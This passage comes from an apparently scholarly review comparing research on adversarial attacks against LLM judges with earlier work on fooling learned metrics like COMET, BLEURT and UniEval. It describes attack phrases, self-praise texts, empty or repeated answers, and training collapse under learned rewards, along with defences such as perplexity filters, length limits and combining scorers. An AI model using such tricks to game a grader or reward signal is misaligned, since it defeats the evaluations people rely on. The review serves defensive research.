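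*Combining unlike scorers.* The best detector in the 2020 paper on the speaking-test attack compared the neural grader's score with that of an older, feature-based grader. Raina, Liusie and Gales cite that paper when they discuss perplexity, and two of them had worked on it, but perplexity is the only detector they test. In an appendix, they attack the trained metric UniEval and find it much more resistant than the prompted judges, except when it scores fluency. They could have used UniEval as a second scorer, since a large gap between its score and the judge's might have exposed the attack phrase.

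Yan and colleagues also report that metrics built on the same pre-trained network tend to give correlated scores. BERTScore and BLEURT, both based on BERT, had a correlation of 0.82 even for translations out of English, but combining the two still prevented the collapse.

*REBEAL* (2026) gives a clearer example of why it helps to use different kinds of metrics together. It measures how often metrics fail to penalise seven kinds of damage to a translation. chrF fails on 98% of texts with swapped names or other entities, compared with 27% for the largest XCOMET model and 23% for the largest MetricX-24. The two learned metrics fail on 12% and 14% of texts in the wrong language, but chrF catches almost all of these. For LLM judges, Li, Xu and colleagues recommend adding fact checks, running the code and verifying the mathematics with a program.

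In 2020, BLEURT's developers included damaged sentences in its training. In 2024, Raina, Liusie and Gales decided against retraining judges on adversarial examples because it is expensive and can make the model worse at other things. Zhao and colleagues retrained a judge this way in 2025, with little sign of harm. The 32-billion-parameter version of the retrained judge reached accuracies of 95.2% and 86.8% on two public benchmarks, ahead of GPT-4o.

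Retraining only partly fixed COMET's problems with numbers, and it had similar limits for Zhao and colleagues' judge. A different kind of scorer may need fewer training examples of such failures. *Remedy-R* (2025) presents a metric that uses a language model to reason about a translation before scoring it. This metric scores empty translations near zero, while XCOMET gives them 73.8 out of 100 and gives copies of the source 82.0.

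Raina, Liusie and Gales applied a perplexity filter to LLM judges and credit their group's 2020 paper for it. Simpler checks did not carry over from earlier work. Li, Xu and colleagues' 15 attacks include an empty answer and an answer repeated 128 times. None of their eight defences checks answer length, although a minimum and maximum length would reject both. He, Wang and colleagues had published such a rule for translation rewards in 2024, together with a language check.

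### The case that judge researchers lost time

Earlier results would have helped the judge-attack papers. In 2024, Raina, Liusie and Gales suggested a trained evaluator such as UniEval as a practical defence, because it resisted their attack phrases. But in 2022, He, Zhang and colleagues had already found that UniEval gave a short text about its own coherence and relevance a higher score than human summaries. The two results are compatible, because that text replaced the summary, while Raina and colleagues added their phrases to the end of one. Still, anyone who knew the earlier result would have tried replacing the summary before suggesting UniEval as a defence.

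Zhao and colleagues noticed the problem of empty replies only after a training run collapsed. In 2022, Pang and colleagues had already seen summaries shrink to almost nothing when they trained with a learned reward, and in 2023 Yan and colleagues had recognised collapses because other metrics fell. A team that monitored the length and variety of its outputs might have stopped the run sooner, though it would still have needed to work out which empty replies fool a judge.

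The BLEURT example is probably the most damaging, because it affects the measurements in a large comparison of attacks. The hotel review had been public for two years when RobustJudge appeared.

### The case that they had to test everything again

The similarities could also come from a shared source, research on adversarial examples for image and text classifiers. About half of Raina, Liusie and Gales's references concern adversarial examples or ways to get past a chatbot's safety training, and the oldest date from the mid-2010s. Two methods from that research appear in both the judge papers and the work that preceded them. Filighera and colleagues adapted Wallace and colleagues' 2019 method of searching for universal phrases, and Zheng, Pang and colleagues cite it too. Leiter and colleagues used BERT-Attack on translation metrics, and Raina, Liusie and Gales cite it. Someone studying LLM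 judges could therefore have learned about universal phrases without reading anything about COMET.

This history fits the work on exam graders better than the work on translation metrics. Yan and colleagues cite no adversarial-example research. They started from minimum risk training and compared their universal translations to the hallucinations that translation systems produce. Deguchi and colleagues started from hubness in search engines.

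Prompted models also behave differently enough from learned metrics that findings about the metrics could have misled a judge researcher. Self-praise worked on UniEval in 2022 but failed on GPT-4 in 2024. When the same search targeted overall summary quality, it produced "outstandingly superexcellently outstandingly summable" on FlanT5, which apparently responds to words of praise, and "whoa boggle righto hah" on UniEval, which apparently responds to something less obvious.

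LLM judges can also fail in ways that have no counterpart in COMET. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* describes judges that solve the question themselves instead of grading the answer, and reports that larger models do this more.

### What the citations can settle

The reference lists show that judge researchers did not rediscover everything independently. Raina, Liusie and Gales took their perplexity check from their group's earlier work on graders, and cite it. The two judge papers with complete counts did not draw openly on the main studies of learned metrics' weaknesses. But two papers are a small sample, and the researchers may have read those studies and left them out because of page limits or a narrow view of what counts as related.

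Reading more of the earlier work would have saved time only if an earlier result would have changed a particular decision, and citations can't establish that. Earlier results often wouldn't have changed decisions about the attacks themselves, because nobody could have predicted from COMET or BLEURT how GPT-4 would react to an imitation of its own prompt. They were more likely to have changed decisions about defences and measurement, because a length limit works the same way whatever the scorer, and BLEURT has the same weaknesses when researchers use it to study judges.
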